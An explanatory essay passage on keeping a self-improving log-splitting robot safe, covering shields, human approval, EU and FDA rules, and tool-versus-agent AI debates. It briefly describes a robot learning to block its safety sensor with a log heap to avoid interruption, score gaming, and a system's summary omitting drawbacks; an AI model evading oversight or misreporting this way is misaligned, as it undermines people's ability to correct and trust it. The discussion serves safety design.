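A shield can also affect what the robot learns. If the shield replaces a swing with a pause, the learning procedure has to record the pause, or the robot will attribute the results to a swing it never made. The robot may also go on proposing dangerous swings indefinitely, because the shield blocks them and the robot receives little penalty for them. It would then be unsafe without the shield.

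Interruptions can give the robot an incentive to avoid them. If people come within 4 metres for five minutes in every hour, the robot splits about 367 logs a day instead of 400. If a heap of split logs happens to hide people from the sensor, the robot is interrupted less and splits more, so training may reinforce building the heap there. The designer should mount the sensor where nothing the robot does can block it.

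### Asking a person first

Another option is to let the robot keep learning but have a person approve each change before the arm uses it.

The cost depends on how often the robot has to wait. At 50 logs an hour, it spends 72 seconds on each log:

| What a person approves | Time the robot waits | Logs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 400 |
| Every log | 18 seconds a log | 320 |
| The settings for each day | 10 minutes a day | 392 |
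| One change in a five-day week | 10 minutes a week | 398 |

Having a person approve every log also limits the gains from improving the robot. If the person needs 18 seconds per log, even an infinitely fast robot could split only 200 an hour. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this point about AI in general in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If people account for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make those decisions more than twice as fast, so its owner has a growing incentive to remove the people.

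Branwen argues that the more users trust a system, the less they check its answers, and cites drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. In chess played with computer help, the human partner was at first an advantage, but by around 2007 human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Branwen also cites Stuart Armstrong's worry that a system's summary of its own proposal may leave out the drawback a person would care about most.

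Approval works better if people see only the doubtful cases. In a system built by Afdideh and colleagues, a program compares each retrained model with fixed standards and sends the doubtful ones to a clinician. In one test, a retrained model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, detected 70.2% of cases. This was above the safety minimum of 65%, but 2.1 percentage points below the original model. The permitted drop was 1.5 points, so the system sent the model for review.

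The comparison with the original model matters because, if each update could be 1.5 points worse than the one before it, ten updates could lose 15 points without anyone being asked. The researchers created the failure in the test on purpose, so the test shows that the rule works as designed but not how often real updates would trigger it.

The chopping robot's designer also objects that every request for approval is a suggestion. One way to avoid these requests is to approve a range of changes in advance. The robot can then make changes within that range without asking, but can't go beyond it. Regulators of medical devices already use this approach, while European law on machines takes a different one.

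### "Its defined task and movement space"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is the law that comes closest to what the designer wants. It applies from 20 January 2027. One of its safety requirements covers any machine that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and works with some autonomy. The machine's control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space".

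The Regulation also requires that it be possible to correct these machines at all times. Their safety software must be able to record the data behind its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. A more general requirement bars changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes it makes while learning, if they could lead to a hazard. Manufacturers must first design out the hazards they can, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally warn users about any that are left.

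These rules apply even to a designer who builds a chopping robot for private use, because under the Regulation anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer. The manufacturer must assess the hazards foreseeable from the way the machine is meant to evolve. This is far easier for a tuner with three numbers than for a reward learner whose future swings nobody can predict.

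The requirement leaves a lot open about better methods:

- It restricts actions, not learning. A robot may discover any number of methods as long as it doesn't act outside its task and space.
- The Regulation's definitions don't include "task". If the manufacturer defines the task as "splitting logs", using a splitter within reach seems to qualify. If the definition is "splitting logs with the axe supplied", it doesn't.
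- The Regulation exists to protect health and safety, so it has no objection to a harmless new swing.

The rules may even require the robot to communicate. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machines to tell operators about their planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why". A designer who removes every means of communication to prevent the robot from suggesting a better swing might therefore break this rule. The robot can announce its next swing without suggesting a better one, and a warning light or a simple display may be enough.

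It is also unclear which machines count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition and that the term covers much more than many engineers might assume. Even a robot whose learning has been frozen may not be exempt.

The Regulation gives manufacturers a reason to keep safety separate from learning. It requires the strictest form of assessment, by an outside body, for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A shield that learns to recognise people would need this assessment, but a learned swing behind a simple, fixed shield wouldn't need it on those grounds, because the swing performs no safety function.

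Under a law the European Union adopted in July 2026, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the EU's AI Act while keeping that act's requirements. The Commission hasn't written the new requirements yet, so it isn't clear how strict they will be.

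Industrial robots also have an international standard, ISO 10218. Its third edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, came out in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, works regardless of what the robot's main program commands. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition also sorts robots into two classes, sets out a test of the maximum force for one of them, and adds cybersecurity requirements. ISO limits the standard to industrial settings and excludes consumer products and service robots, so it could cover a chopping robot in a sawmill but not one in a garden.

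### Permission to learn within a range

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices and lets manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

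A plan for the chopping robot might look like this:

- **Changes:** force between 6 and 12, and an angle within 10 degrees of vertical. Nothing else may change.
- **Testing:** the new setting must split at least as many of 200 test logs at the first blow as the original setting did. The robot never practises on logs from the test pile.
- **Risks:** a harder blow may throw splinters further, so the robot returns to its old setting if any piece lands more than 2 metres away.

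Within this plan, the robot could improve every day without anyone being asked or notified. The FDA will consider plans for changes that software makes automatically, and recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those changes. But the changes have to keep the device within its intended use, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes a plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

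One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the designer's problem. A hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. Retraining doesn't reduce them, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins, which nobody had asked it to do. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs to submit a new application to do so, because the plan didn't cover prediction or say how to test it. In another example, a program that highlights possible cancers becomes 20% faster at processing images. Its plan allowed for greater speed, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new application.

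So under the FDA's approach, a learner can still find something unexpected, but the manufacturer can't sell the discovery until someone has checked it. This requires a manufacturer who tests the retrained model and reports honestly. A robot that updates itself in a yard has nobody in this role unless the designer takes it on.

Manufacturers have used such plans for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a locked program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse in particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

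Freyer and colleagues, writing about a European proposal for similar plans, note that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and that manufacturers of innovative products often can't anticipate them. They also say that under current European rules, the paperwork and cost of getting updates approved often lead manufacturers to sell static models. Tight rules on learning may therefore result in machines that don't learn at all. That would be a loss for patients, though a static model might be acceptable to the designer of the chopping robot.

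None of these rules forbids self-improvement as such. In late 2026 some US politicians proposed a ban on AI that builds better AI, but no such ban had become law by early December.

### Will limited machines lose out?

A limit is of little use if everyone who adopts it loses to competitors who don't. Branwen argues that this will happen to *tool AI*, meaning systems that give people information and leave all decisions and actions to them.

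Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, had proposed tools as a safer form of advanced AI in 2011 and 2012. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would work out the best route and then drive it. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to trick its user, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. His tools would only make suggestions, but the chopping robot's designer wants a robot that acts without making any.

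Branwen argues on economic grounds that people want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to reach a destination. A company that lets its system act will therefore be faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person.

The other argument is that a system that can choose what to look at, what to try and which data to learn from will usually learn more from the same effort. Suppose 1,000 logs lie in order of thickness, and the robot wants to know the thickest one it can split with one blow. If it can choose, it tries the middle log. If that log splits, the answer is in the thicker half, and if not, in the thinner half. Each blow halves the range, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so ten blows are enough. A robot that has to take logs in random order still has about 20 candidates left after 100 blows.

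Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do everything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. "Good" here also means scoring well, and a system that scores better can still do the task worse, like the robot that cut each log into 40 sticks.

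The learning argument is stronger, but it supports less freedom than Branwen wants it to. The robot in the example gains a great deal from choosing its next log, but being able to leave the yard, rewrite its software or order a splitter would add nothing. A learner needs control over its experiments, and the designer can grant that inside a small, shielded zone.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues more broadly that AI can do everything we want from it as a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, limited resources and a deadline. Some of these services would develop new ones. In the yard, one system could look for better swings in a simulator, another could test them, and the robot would only chop. Under this arrangement, a society could make fast progress without a single machine that pursues progress as its own goal.

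It doesn't fully answer the economic argument, though. Somebody has to connect the services, and every person who approves a handover slows the chain down. Owners will be tempted to automate the handovers too, and a chain of narrow services with no human approval between them may behave much like one broad agent.

More recent advocates of narrow tools accept that competition won't produce restraint by itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre wants laws and liability rules to discourage that combination and favour powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

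### Do specialised systems still win?

How much is lost by keeping a system narrow depends on how well narrow systems do their own tasks, and the record is mixed. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method, and it could do nothing else. But Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4, with carefully written prompts but no medical fine-tuning, scored higher on medical exam questions than Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. In mathematics, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, and gold-medal standard in 2025 with a version of its general-purpose model, Gemini.

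Results also differ for robots, the most relevant comparison. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 matched the versions that had practised each job separately, but part of its skill came from their experience. GPT-6 Astra did badly at precise work when it controlled robot arms directly, and the cable-plugging robot became fast only with the help of a small network trained just for that job.

Specialised systems seem to compete well with general ones where success is easy to measure and the work needs speed or precision. General models have the advantage where a job depends on language, broad knowledge or unusual situations. Splitting a log is mostly the first kind of work, so the designer probably loses little by using a narrow controller for the axe. Telling a log from a lunchbox, or noticing that a child has climbed onto the woodpile, is closer to the kind of work that suits a general model.

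A general-purpose model and a tuner can share the job. The model could watch the yard and send the robot one of two signals, "log, nobody near" or "anything else", while the tuner controls the swing and a fixed shield can stop the swing. The model might contain detailed information about hydraulic splitters, but it couldn't recommend one using only those two signals.
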